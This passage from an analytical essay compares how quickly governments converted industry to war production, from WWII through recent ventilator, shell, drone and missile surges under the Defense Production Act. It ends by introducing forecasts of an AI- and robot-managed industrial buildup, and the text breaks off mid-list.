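For civilian goods, Nelson tried to keep decisions about materials separate from decisions about products. When newsprint ran short, the Army wanted the WPB to stop newspapers from using it for comic strips. Nelson was willing to limit how much paper a publisher received, but he refused to tell publishers what to print on it. He thought a government that could ban comic strips would eventually ban cartoons, and perhaps editorials.

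Managers made most of the decisions inside the factory. Nelson wrote that it was not up to him "to tell industry how to do its job". But the WPB occasionally rearranged a plant's orders, or forced the immediate delivery of parts for escort ships and landing craft. It could also requisition property, though the threat of it was usually enough.

Public ownership did not change this very much. The government owned Willow Run, but Ford decided how to build the bombers, and the War Department left the company in charge even when deliveries ran late in 1943.

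## Speed and control in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan

The American government could stop carmakers from making cars, but it left most decisions inside the factory to managers. Several other governments had more power over industry, or claimed it, so their records offer a rough test of whether tighter control brings faster conversion. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates the percentage of national income that each great power spent on the war:

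| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Peak arms output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | Around December 1943 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | Early 1944 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – | July 1944 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 1944 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 1944 |

The Soviet figures are in prewar prices, while the others are in each year's prices. Soviet weapons became much cheaper during the war and food became more expensive, so using each year's prices would greatly understate the Soviet effort.

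"Speed" can mean how quickly a country moved resources into the war or how quickly its arms output grew. The growth figures below come from Harrison (1989), *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom*, except Japan's, which comes from rough estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former War Production Board economist, that appear in Harrison (1988), *Resource mobilization for World War II*.

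| | Largest two-year rise in military share | Growth in arms output | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31–32 points (1941–43) | 6.7 times | 3 years from 1941 |
| Britain | 38 points (1939–41) | 6.5 times | Just over 4 years from late 1939 |
| Germany | 29 points (1939–41) | 6.3 times | 6 years from 1938 |
| Soviet Union | 44 points (1940–42) | 6.7 times | 6 years from 1938 |
| Japan | 43 points (1942–44) | About 6 times | 4 years from 1940 |

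The Soviet Union made the largest shift but took twice as long as the United States to multiply its arms output by the same factor. In the late 1930s, it was already making about five times as many munitions a year as the United States.

The military share of Soviet output also rose partly because the rest of the economy collapsed. On Harrison's figures, total output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, while real military spending rose about 2.4 times. If total output had held steady, the same military spending would have raised the share from 17 to about 40 per cent, instead of 61.

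A high military share did not guarantee many weapons, either. In 1941 Britain spent 3.4 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent 0.8 times as much. Germany was paying for a very large army that had less equipment per soldier than its enemies' armies.

### Germany and Speer's "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer became German armaments minister in February 1942. By July 1944 the official index of arms production had more than tripled, despite Allied bombing, and many historians credited Speer. They pointed out that his ministry reduced the number of weapon types, limited design changes and made firms share their methods. It also switched from contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a percentage to fixed-price contracts.

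*Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) argues that the index makes Speer's record look better than it was. His staff chose the first two months of 1942 as the starting point, when output was unusually low, and left out the large increase between 1938 and 1940. They counted weapons made in occupied countries, including Poland, where arms output for Germany nearly quadrupled under Speer. They also counted old planes that had only been repaired.

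Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the arms industry as a whole. They find that output expanded continuously, with no break in the trend in 1942, and that only 1941 stands out. They call the armament miracle a statistical construct.

The extra weapons were real, however. Harrison's figures show German output of both combat aircraft and tanks roughly tripling between 1942 and 1944, though the aircraft count somewhat exaggerates the growth because Germany was switching from bombers to smaller fighters. The dispute is mainly about what caused the increase and when those causes began. Adam Tooze, a historian of the Nazi economy, told Laurence Rees in an interview that any modern industrial economy would produce more if given a single target. Workers improve with practice, large volumes lower costs, and Speer ruthlessly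 moved resources into priority programmes.

### Inside the German aircraft firms

Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German arms production. Budraß and colleagues studied the industry using the annual audits of seven firms that represented about half of the country's aircraft producers. The auditors recorded costs, prices and workers, and sometimes every machine a firm had bought.

Six of the seven firms worked on the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber that the air ministry chose in 1938 as one of its main weapons. Junkers, which designed the plane, made all its parts. The other firms specialised in parts such as wings and tails, or in final assembly. Junkers also acted as a state agency, with the right to distribute materials and labour among the other firms and direct what they made.

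Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 hours of work per plane in October 1939. By August 1941, six months before Speer took office, they needed 15,317, a fall of 85 per cent in under two years. Boeing took three years to cut the hours for a B-17 by 89 per cent. Average hours rose briefly in spring 1940, when two new firms joined, and again in spring 1941, when the firms changed to a new version of the plane.

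Across all seven firms, value added per manual worker grew fastest before Speer's time:

| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, % | 17.3 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The figures may exaggerate the slowdown, because they measure value added in current prices and the air ministry kept lowering the prices it paid. Longer working hours have the opposite effect on the figures. Junkers had reduced the work per plane to about 7,000 hours by the end of its 1942–43 accounting year, so learning had clearly not stopped.

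Individual workers can't have done most of the learning, because turnover was too high. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees each year, and new recruits made up about 40 per cent of the workforce. Managers improved the production system instead. At Siebel, another of the firms, final assembly of a Ju 88 took nine workers in 1941 and an average of 2.2 in 1943, after the firm introduced assembly lines.

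Much of the growth in output came from more factories and more workers. Before 1941 the firms' plant and equipment grew by an average of 18.3 per cent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 per cent. Both kept growing afterwards, and Budraß and colleagues consider this growth the main source of extra output from 1942.

Many of the later workers had no choice. In September 1943 foreign civilians made up more than a third of Junkers' employees, and Germany had brought many such workers in by force. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, concentration-camp prisoners made up 11 per cent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944. Any comparison of German and American speed has to account for this forced labour.

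*Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009), the journal version of the study, also finds that output and productivity grew much more continuously than the official index implies. The air ministry kept aircraft largely outside Speer's control until March 1944, so the aircraft firms' growth shows that arms output could rise quickly without him, but not how much difference he made to tanks or ammunition.

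### Prices, orders and the freedom of German firms

The German air ministry began using fixed-price contracts in spring 1937, five years before Speer's reform, to stop firms from padding their costs. Officials set a price for each batch of planes based on the costs of earlier batches and the savings they expected as the firm gained experience. If the firm built the batch for less, it kept the difference, up to a profit of 10 per cent of sales.

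Costs usually fell faster than officials expected. Siebel cut the labour cost of a set of wings by about 25 per cent over four batches in 1942, after the ministry had apparently decided that little was left to learn. At Junkers, profit per plane rose while the price was fixed and fell whenever the ministry cut the price. Junkers may have held back some improvements until after a price cut, when they would add to profits under the new price.

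The incentive weakened during the war because the ministry sometimes took profits back, as when it reduced Arado's 1940 profit from 13.5 to 9 per cent of sales. Even so, these contracts gave managers a stronger reason to save labour than the usual American ones, under which the government repaid whatever a firm spent.

Direct orders often lowered productivity. In 1940 the government told Heinkel's Oranienburg plant to switch from building He 111 bombers to making Ju 88 wings. The plant had to switch again to the He 177 bomber in 1942, and to the Fw 190 fighter about two years later. Workers had to learn new tasks each time, and the plant's labour productivity fell from the highest of the seven firms in 1940 to one of the lowest.

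Henschel had a similar experience in 1943. The air ministry told it to prepare to build a new heavy fighter, then withdrew the order when the changeover was almost complete. The firm went back to making Ju 88s, and the government cancelled those in 1944. German officials had plenty of power to redirect these plants, but they used it so often that the plants built fewer aircraft.

Historians disagree about how free German firms were. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms still had ample room to plan their own production and investment, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war projects, they say, the state usually offered a choice of contracts and let firms refuse. Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that by 1938 the state ran a comprehensive system of rationing and allocation.

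The two positions are partly compatible. A firm that can turn down a contract is free in one sense, but it has few alternatives if the state also decides which firms get steel and workers. Evidence from the aircraft industry cannot show which position is right, because the state owned all or part of several aircraft firms. Managers in the industry still responded to profit. At Junkers, profit-linked bonuses made up 20 to 50 per cent of a board member's pay.

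The German government was also less unified than its reputation suggests. Hermann Göring controlled aircraft, Walther Funk the civilian economy and Speer most other weapons, while Fritz Sauckel's labour office resisted Speer's attempts to direct German workers. In 1988 Harrison thought this division had left large reserves of labour and factory capacity unused. By 1998 he had concluded that Germany mobilised its civilian economy fairly fully early in the war, and that any slack was due to waste within the arms industry.

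### The Soviet Union: command and improvisation

Soviet leaders had very wide powers and faced the worst emergency of any Allied great power. Germany invaded in June 1941, and by 1942 the Soviet Union had lost territory that had held about 84 million people before the war. To save its arms industry, it moved factories out of the German army's path and restarted them elsewhere.

Stalin put individual members of the war cabinet in charge of particular products. Lavrentiy Beria took armaments and ammunition, Georgy Malenkov aircraft, and Vyacheslav Molotov tanks. They ruled by decree and dealt with shortages when these became intolerable. But Harrison also stresses that local managers and workers were already converting factories without instructions in the first days of the invasion, and that they carried out much of the evacuation without asking Moscow.

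Prewar planning probably made this easier. The government had placed arms orders with civilian factories across the country during the 1930s, partly so that they could convert at once if war came. Many managers therefore knew what their factory was supposed to make.

Soviet arms output rose even as the country lost territory. Factories made about 800 tanks and self-propelled guns a month in the second half of 1941 and about 2,000 a month in 1942. Combat aircraft production rose from roughly 1,400 a month to 1,800.

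The rest of the Soviet economy was, in Harrison's words, "in an utter shambles" by the end of 1941. Arms factories depended on coal, steel, electricity and railways, and their workers needed food and housing. Leaders had taken resources from all of these as each pushed their own weapon. Some evacuated factories stood idle at their new sites because they lacked workers or materials.

Harrison's estimates of total output and military spending imply that Soviet nonmilitary output fell by roughly two-thirds between 1940 and 1942. The loss per person was smaller, though still enormous, because so many people now lived under German occupation. Harrison doubts that the Soviet Union could have kept up its 1942 effort for longer than a year.

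Two changes relieved the pressure. By the end of 1942 a new Operations Bureau had taken over setting priorities from the separate leaders, and more resources went to steel, energy and transport. Foreign aid also grew, and may have been worth about a sixth of national income in 1943 and 1944. The share of Soviet national income spent on the war, after subtracting net imports, fell from 66 per cent in 1942 to 52 per cent in 1944, while arms output kept rising.

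Official Soviet statistics understated the growth in weapons production, whereas Speer's exaggerated it. Harrison's *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* finds that the understatement was large, apparently because the official index measured spending at current prices, which were falling.

### Britain: planning by committee

Britain ran its war economy mainly through committees and a strong civil service. By the middle of the war, officials controlled labour, raw materials, investment and most trade. This system was more unified than Germany's, although Britain was a parliamentary democracy.

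The best-known exception was Lord Beaverbrook, a friend of Churchill's who became minister of aircraft production in May 1940. Beaverbrook hated formal programmes, and admirers credited him with a "magical" increase in fighter output during the Battle of Britain. As with Speer, much of the groundwork came earlier. According to Harrison, the factories, programmes and designs Beaverbrook inherited, and the shock of France's defeat, may have mattered more than he did. Beaverbrook's methods may also have disrupted other industries.

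The timing supports this. British aircraft output, measured by weight, rose 77 per cent between the first and second quarters of 1940. Beaverbrook was in office for only about half of the second quarter, which was too short a time to build and equip a new factory.

Total British arms output reached 4.2 times its late-1939 level by early 1942. It then grew much more slowly than American or German output, and for most of 1942 it was within 15 to 18 per cent of its peak. Britain had started with unemployed workers and spare factories, but by then it was running out of people.

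The government responded by budgeting labour. About every six months, officials compared the number of workers available with the number that the armed forces, the arms ministries and civilian industry wanted. The arms ministries' draft programmes always needed more workers than the ministries could have, so officials cut the programmes. In March 1941 Churchill had also limited the army to 2 million soldiers, a ceiling he later raised slightly. Harrison estimates that Britain could sustain roughly one arms worker and two civilian workers for each soldier. If the army had taken more men, it would have run short of either weapons or food.

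The economist Austin Robinson, at the Ministry of Production, designed a weekly index of arms output to check progress. It reached the minister by nine on Monday morning and covered output up to midday on Saturday. If output had dropped, Robinson's staff telephoned the ministry concerned and could send experts to a bombed factory.

Harrison used Robinson's papers and letters to reconstruct how the index worked. The index combined army equipment, the weight of finished aircraft and a stand-in for warships. Ships left the yards too irregularly for a weekly count, so Robinson used the number of people who were working on naval orders four and a half months earlier. This method assumed that output per worker never changed.

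These shortcuts made the index fast but unreliable. It fell from 120 to 85 in one week in August 1943 because of holidays. Later that year it ran up to 20 points below the monthly version, and the ministry stopped publishing it. Robinson also knew that a rising total could mislead, because factories could always raise it by "producing more of things that were not wanted". The index might also fall when a plant switched from an obsolete bomber to a better one, even though the air force gained.

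Britain's labour figures were less accurate than officials realised at the time. For the end of 1941, officials counted 1.21 million people working on Ministry of Supply orders and 1.10 million on aircraft orders. Postwar revisions raised these numbers to 1.43 million and 1.29 million, so the wartime count had missed about 400,000 workers in a system built around allocating labour. British officials had better information than most, and strong powers to act on it, but their figures still contained large errors.

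### Japan: central control without materials

In 1939, when Japan was fighting only China, it already spent as large a share of its income on war as Germany did. The share rose by only 11 percentage points over the next three years, to 33 per cent in 1942, then jumped to 76 per cent in 1944, shortly before the economy collapsed.

Harrison argues that Japan's main problem was the loss of imports. Japan depended on overseas trade for fuel and industrial materials, and the Allied blockade cut these off. It also got less than it had hoped from the territories it conquered, most of which were poor and had little industry. Weak central control does not explain the delay very well, since Harrison describes the economy as highly centralised by the later years of the war. Officials could order a factory to make aircraft, but the factory still needed aluminium and oil.

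Within those limits, Japan redirected its industry sharply towards a few products. It made 21,000 combat aircraft in 1944, more than six times as many as in 1941, while its annual tank production fell from about 1,000 to 400. By 1944 aircraft and naval equipment made up 83 per cent of Japanese arms production, the highest share among the five countries compared in Harrison's *World War II* (2019). But even in its best year, Japan made only about a seventh as many munitions as the United States.

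### What so few cases can show

Historians once explained the share of resources each Ally devoted to the war by how centrally it planned its economy and how close it was to the fighting. The Soviet Union ranked first on both, Britain second and the United States third, and the shares seemed to follow the same order. With only three countries, nobody can tell whether planning or closeness to the fighting made the difference.

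Adding the Axis powers weakens both explanations. Italy never spent more than 23 per cent of its income on the war, even when Allied troops were landing on its territory. Japan centralised control, but its military share rose late. The Soviet Union moved resources fastest while its administration was in disorder. In his 1998 study, Harrison concludes that detailed controls mattered less than keeping an economy connected under stress, so that food still reached towns and fuel reached factories.

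Harrison's 2019 lecture plots military effort against prewar income per head and finds that richer countries generally mobilised more. The Soviet Union is the great exception, since it mobilised far more than its income would predict. Harrison concludes that it helped to start with either a wealthy free-market economy or totalitarian control and indifference to the population's suffering, and that "Nothing in between made much difference."

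The evidence for the totalitarian route comes essentially from one country. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov, in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”*, argue that the political system affected the scale of mobilisation less than economic circumstances did. They think the loss of national output was often a central factor in the growth of military production. The Soviet figures for 1940–42 partly fit their view. The collapse of civilian output accounts for nearly half of the rise in the military share, but it does not explain why real military spending more than doubled.

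Six great powers are too small a sample for estimating how many months a given amount of control saves. They differed in wealth, spare capacity and access to imports, and only some of them were invaded or heavily bombed. The United States had relatively loose controls and the fastest growth in arms output, but it also had idle workers, foreign orders and factories safe from attack.

The cases still show that more control does not reliably mean faster conversion. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, arms output surged before officials had a working system for allocating materials and labour. They built those systems largely to deal with shortages that the surge had made worse.

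## Whether industry can still be redirected that fast

Governments have tried several times since 2020 to multiply the output of some product in a hurry. The table compares these efforts with American ammunition production early in the Second World War. The last column gives the doubling time, the time in which output doubles:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(final rate ÷ starting rate)

| Product | Starting rate | Target | Result | Doubling time |
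|---|---|---|---|---|
| US explosives and ammunition, 1940–42 | 140 (index) | – | 2,167 (index) | 6 months |
| GM ventilators | About 200 a month, early 2020 | 30,000 by end of August 2020 | On time | Under 1 month |
| Ford ventilators | About 3 a day, early 2020 | 50,000 by 13 July 2020 | About seven weeks late | Under 1 month |
| US 155 mm shells | About 14,000 a month, February 2022 | 100,000 a month by late 2025 | About 40,000 a month by autumn 2024, and no more the next summer | 21 months, up to autumn 2024 |
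| European shell capacity | About 300,000 a year, 2022 | 2 million a year by end of 2025 | Half of a first million delivered to Ukraine on time | 17 months, if the target was met |
| Ukrainian attack drones | About 20,000 a month, early 2024 | 1 million in 2024 | About 200,000 a month, early 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Patriot interceptors | About 600 a year, 2025 | 2,000 a year within seven years | Still under way | 4 years, if on schedule |

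Production of ventilators and small drones grew faster than wartime ammunition production, while production of shells and missiles grew much more slowly. The products that grew fastest started from very low output, as ammunition did in 1940.

### Ventilators in 2020

General Motors (GM) and Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, began working together on 20 March 2020, according to Gardner Web's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. GM converted a car-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and started mass production in mid-April. The government's $489.4 million contract called for 6,132 ventilators by 1 June and 30,000 by the end of August. GM delivered the last ventilator on 31 August.

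General Motors (2020) said it filled the whole order in 154 days, finishing a ventilator about every seven minutes. That rate is an average over every hour of the 154 days, which began at the end of March, before the government announced the contract. GM had said it could make 10,000 ventilators a month, but the delivery schedule required only about 8,000 a month from June to August.

Ford worked with General Electric on a much simpler, air-powered machine from a small Florida firm. Each cost the government about $6,700, compared with $16,300 for GM's. The American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE* gives 13 July as the deadline for all 50,000 machines, but Ford didn't finish until around the end of August.

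Both companies had unusual advantages. The pandemic had closed their car plants, so they had idle workers and engineers, and they were copying machines that already worked. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had also said it would build ventilators with or without a government order. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against GM on 27 March, a week after the work had begun. The order mattered more for GM's suppliers than for GM, because the government could require them to sell parts to GM.

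By the time GM finished, only about 2,100 Covid patients in the United States were on ventilators, according to *General Motors and Ventec Have Delivered 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). Industry had met the target, but the forecast behind it was wrong, as officials had feared a far higher number in the spring.

The conversion to ventilators was easy to reverse. HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) reports that Ford's plant went back to making car parts, while GM handed the Kokomo plant to Ventec, which kept making ventilators there.

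### Shells, drones and tanks since 2022

American production of 155 mm artillery shells has grown more slowly than the Army planned, although a shell is a steel body filled with explosive and looks easy to mass-produce. American plants made about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Army ran its existing production lines harder and paid for new ones, and output nearly tripled by autumn 2024. Output then stayed at about 40,000 a month, and in 2025 the Army postponed its target of 100,000 a month to 2026.

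One difficulty was that the United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s and bought it abroad. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky only in November 2024, and did not expect it until about 2028.

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they delivered only about half by then. European firms were exporting a large share of their shells to other customers, and many wanted long-term orders before they would build new production lines. Capacity grew quickly once the orders came, though the figure in the table is what officials expected plants to be able to make, which may be more than they actually made.

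Of all the weapons, Ukraine's attack drones had the fastest growth in output. Most are small "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers using video from an on-board camera. Ukrainian officials say monthly output rose about tenfold during 2024. Outsiders cannot easily check a wartime government's figures, but even a much smaller increase would be faster than any the United States or Europe achieved in shell production.

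Hundreds of Ukrainian firms assemble these drones, some in small workshops. They mostly use motors, batteries and cameras from China, whose factories already made such parts in huge numbers for civilian drones. Ukraine was therefore expanding the last stage of an existing supply chain, much as American shipyards in the 1940s could draw on a large steel industry.

Russia's starting output is harder to establish, but in early 2024 NATO officials estimated that the country was making about 250,000 artillery rounds a month, well over twice what the United States and Europe could make for Ukraine. Russia had kept Soviet-era arms plants open with spare capacity, and its state-owned firms could add shifts without waiting for a profitable contract.

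Russian officials also claimed more than 1,500 tanks for 2023. Most were old tanks that factories had taken from storage and refurbished. Speer's staff similarly inflated figures for German aircraft output by counting repaired planes. The refurbished tanks are real weapons, but Russia can produce them at that rate only until it runs out of old ones worth repairing.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

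Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It originally gave the president seven sets of powers, some of them similar to those of the War Production Board. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. These covered requisitioning property, setting wages and prices, settling labour disputes, and controlling consumer and property loans.

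The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain:

| Part of the Act | What a president can do | Recent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make firms accept government contracts and fill them first; allocate scarce materials | Ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic |
| Title III | Pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Munitions after Russia's invasion; minerals and energy since 2025 |
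| Title VII | Arrange voluntary agreements among firms; keep a reserve of executives for government service | Missile parts in 2026 |

Title I is the modern form of the wartime priority rating, and like its predecessor it cannot create parts that are in short supply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, so a rating is a poor way to make a car company produce missiles it has not already agreed to produce.

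The power to allocate materials is broader and could come closer to the WPB's controls, but presidents have rarely used it. According to the Congressional Research Service, before using Title I a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market.

The government can pay for conversion under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress must pass a law to allow purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortage, unless an emergency waiver applies.

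Presidents have interpreted "national defence" very broadly when using the Defense Production Act. The Biden administration used the Act for clean energy. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Officials have also threatened to use the Act against an AI company.

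Most of these powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, but let them lapse for about ten months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The power to arrange voluntary agreements, in section 708, does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. If it passes, a president who wants to give a weapons programme priority over civilian orders will first have to declare an emergency.

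### Missiles and the Iran war

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 used up American missiles much faster than factories could replace them. The Associated Press' *Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks* (2026) gives estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for two missiles that shoot down other missiles:

| Interceptors in stock | Before the war | At the April ceasefire | After further fighting, by August |
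|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

In January, before the war, Lockheed Martin agreed to raise output of the newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 a year over seven years. Replacing the roughly 1,500 missing Patriots would take two and a half years at the old rate, even if the United States kept every one. At the new rate it would take nine months, but Lockheed first has to build up to that rate.

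On 11 June, Trump found that weaknesses in munitions production "may pose a direct threat" to national defence (*Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708*, Federal Register, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the items in shortest supply. Trump authorised the Pentagon to seek voluntary agreements with industry, which let competitors coordinate with some protection from antitrust law but don't require any firm to join.

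In August Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, gave arms makers 21 days to submit plans for faster production. "Years-long development cycles are not acceptable," he wrote. The Pentagon said the exercise would inform the budget for the 2028 fiscal year, which does not start until October 2027.

Less than a month after Feinberg's letter, and during a missile shortage, Congress made it harder to speed up production. It had not agreed on a full budget, so it passed a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding until 11 December. The law bars the Pentagon from using that money to start making new products, to raise production above the rates that 2026 funds supported, or to make some new multi-year purchases (Congressional Record, 2026). These conditions are standard for stopgap funding and don't apply to money from other laws.

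In November, senators proposed a remedy in a bill with $47.2 billion for munitions. Most of the money is for multi-year contracts to increase production of nine types, including both interceptors, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee argued that progress depends on steady funding increases and that one-off payments will not be enough.

In 1940 a dispute over profit limits held up aircraft contracts for months. The 2026 budget fight may similarly delay missiles, and any such delay would add to the time it takes to build them.

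### The talks with carmakers

In April 2026, the Pentagon approached GM and Ford about weapons work. In June, Lockheed Martin and GM Defense, GM's military subsidiary, announced that they would work together to apply car-industry methods to munitions.

Accounts differ on how far that partnership has gone. Großwald's *Trump Invokes the Defense Production Act for Solid Rocket Motors and Guidance* calls it early-stage and exploratory. Chilton (2026), in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, writes that GM has agreed to build parts for Patriot missiles. An agreement in principle would fit both descriptions and still leave GM some way from delivering parts in volume.

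By late November the Pentagon was also talking to GM, Ford, the Canadian parts maker Magna and other manufacturers about drones. The carmakers would supply parts to drone companies, not assemble whole drones. *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, lists motors, actuators, sensors and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). GM was considering motors about the size of those in riding lawnmowers.

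No one had signed a deal. The Pentagon wants to buy millions of drones and has concluded that American drone companies, many of them small, cannot make enough parts. The carmakers worry about low margins, unsteady demand and the effect of weapons work on their reputations. The Pentagon has combined the drone programmes of several military branches to make the contracts more attractive.

Carmakers elsewhere face similar requests. Renault has committed to making drones with the French defence company Thales, and the Japanese government is trying to persuade car-parts suppliers to make drones too.

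The American carmakers were still negotiating over drone parts seven months after the first approach. GM began making ventilators about a month after its first contact with Ventec. In 1942 the car industry finished most of its conversion about five months after the WPB stopped it from making cars.

### Why some products scale faster

Complexity explains part of the difference. An attack drone is a few motors, a battery, a camera and a radio on a frame, and a workshop can assemble it from parts anyone can buy. A Patriot interceptor has to hit another missile in flight, so it needs a rocket motor and a guidance system that only a few firms can make.

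Spare capacity matters too. Complexity can't explain why shell production grew so much more slowly than ventilator production, since ventilators have many more parts. GM and Ford had empty plants in 2020, and Russia had old arms factories to reopen. The American shell industry had shrunk to fit peacetime orders. It could add shifts for a while, but then it needed new forging lines, explosives and propellant.

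Foreign suppliers can speed up a surge or block it. Chinese parts let Ukraine expand drone production in months, but China has restricted exports of some drone components and could cut off the supply. American law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese parts, so the Pentagon has to pay for a domestic supply of parts that Ukrainian firms could order from China.

Military buyers also have to approve a part before a supplier can sell it to them in volume. This "qualification" can take a long time because a faulty igniter can destroy a missile or kill the crew firing it. In 2020 US regulators issued an emergency authorisation that sped up the approval of ventilators. For weapons, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were still preparing to survey about 500 manufacturers in November 2026 on how the cost and delay of qualification hold back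 3D-printed parts.

The last difference is that military spending is now a much smaller share of the economy. Even the large budget senators proposed for 2027 is 3.22 per cent of gross domestic product, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In 1943 the United States spent about 42 per cent of its national income on the war.

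Military work is optional for a carmaker. The Pentagon thinks the drone market could reach $30 billion. GM and Ford together take in more than $350 billion a year, so winning the entire market would add less than a tenth to their sales, and the talks cover only supplying parts. They can hold out for better margins or turn the work down.

The government could remove the commercial obstacles fastest. It could guarantee orders for several years, pay for the tooling and accept the risk of idle plants, as the Defense Plant Corporation did in the 1940s. It would still have to wait for rocket motors and TNT. The slow pace of 2026 reflects a government that has asked for a surge without yet committing the money or using the compulsion that the wartime government relied on, so it is weak evidence of how fast American industry could move with both.

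### Data centres

AI data centres show how fast companies can increase investment when money is not the obstacle. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from under $250 billion in 2024 to around $400 billion in 2025, and much of it went on data centres. Nobody had to order them to build, because each expected to profit or feared falling behind the others.

Some of the construction was very fast. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, which it said took 122 days. The project was partly a conversion of an existing building, and xAI bought finished chips from Nvidia.

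Electricity was harder to get. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Other companies then competed for the same kinds of equipment, and makers of large turbines and transformers began quoting waits of several years.

The supply of chips depends on an even smaller group of factories. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and on a few companies for the fast memory they need. For much of 2023 and 2024, TSMC's capacity to package chips and memory together limited how many Nvidia could sell. New chip factories take years to build, even for an experienced, well-funded company. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, roughly a year longer than the average wartime aircraft plant took to reach full output.

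## How fast an AI-managed buildup could grow

Every buildup so far has depended on the number of human workers available. Forecasts of an AI-managed buildup assume that robots will eventually do the physical work, directed by AI systems at least as capable as people. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, and growth would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce. Its speed would depend on how long each cycle takes and how much of the necessary industry exists at the start.

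### What robots can do now, and how many there are

Today's robots can do some factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Longer jobs need much higher reliability, because a robot that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time.

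General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave several models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The forecasts below mostly assume robots that can do almost any manual job, which is well beyond either result.

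Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432 per cent on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher Chinese count. The organisations may define humanoids differently. The Chinese maker Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled machines from its own total of about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

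Shipments grew 5.3-fold in a year by IDC's figures, doubling about every five months. The figures also imply output of roughly 50,000 a year, the starting point for the comparisons below. Growth has already surprised forecasters at the bank Morgan Stanley, which raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

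### Forethought's three stages

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to have three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually microscopic machines build things atom by atom.

In the first stage, Forethought expects physical output to rise about tenfold, which a summary by Forethought says could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies three gains:

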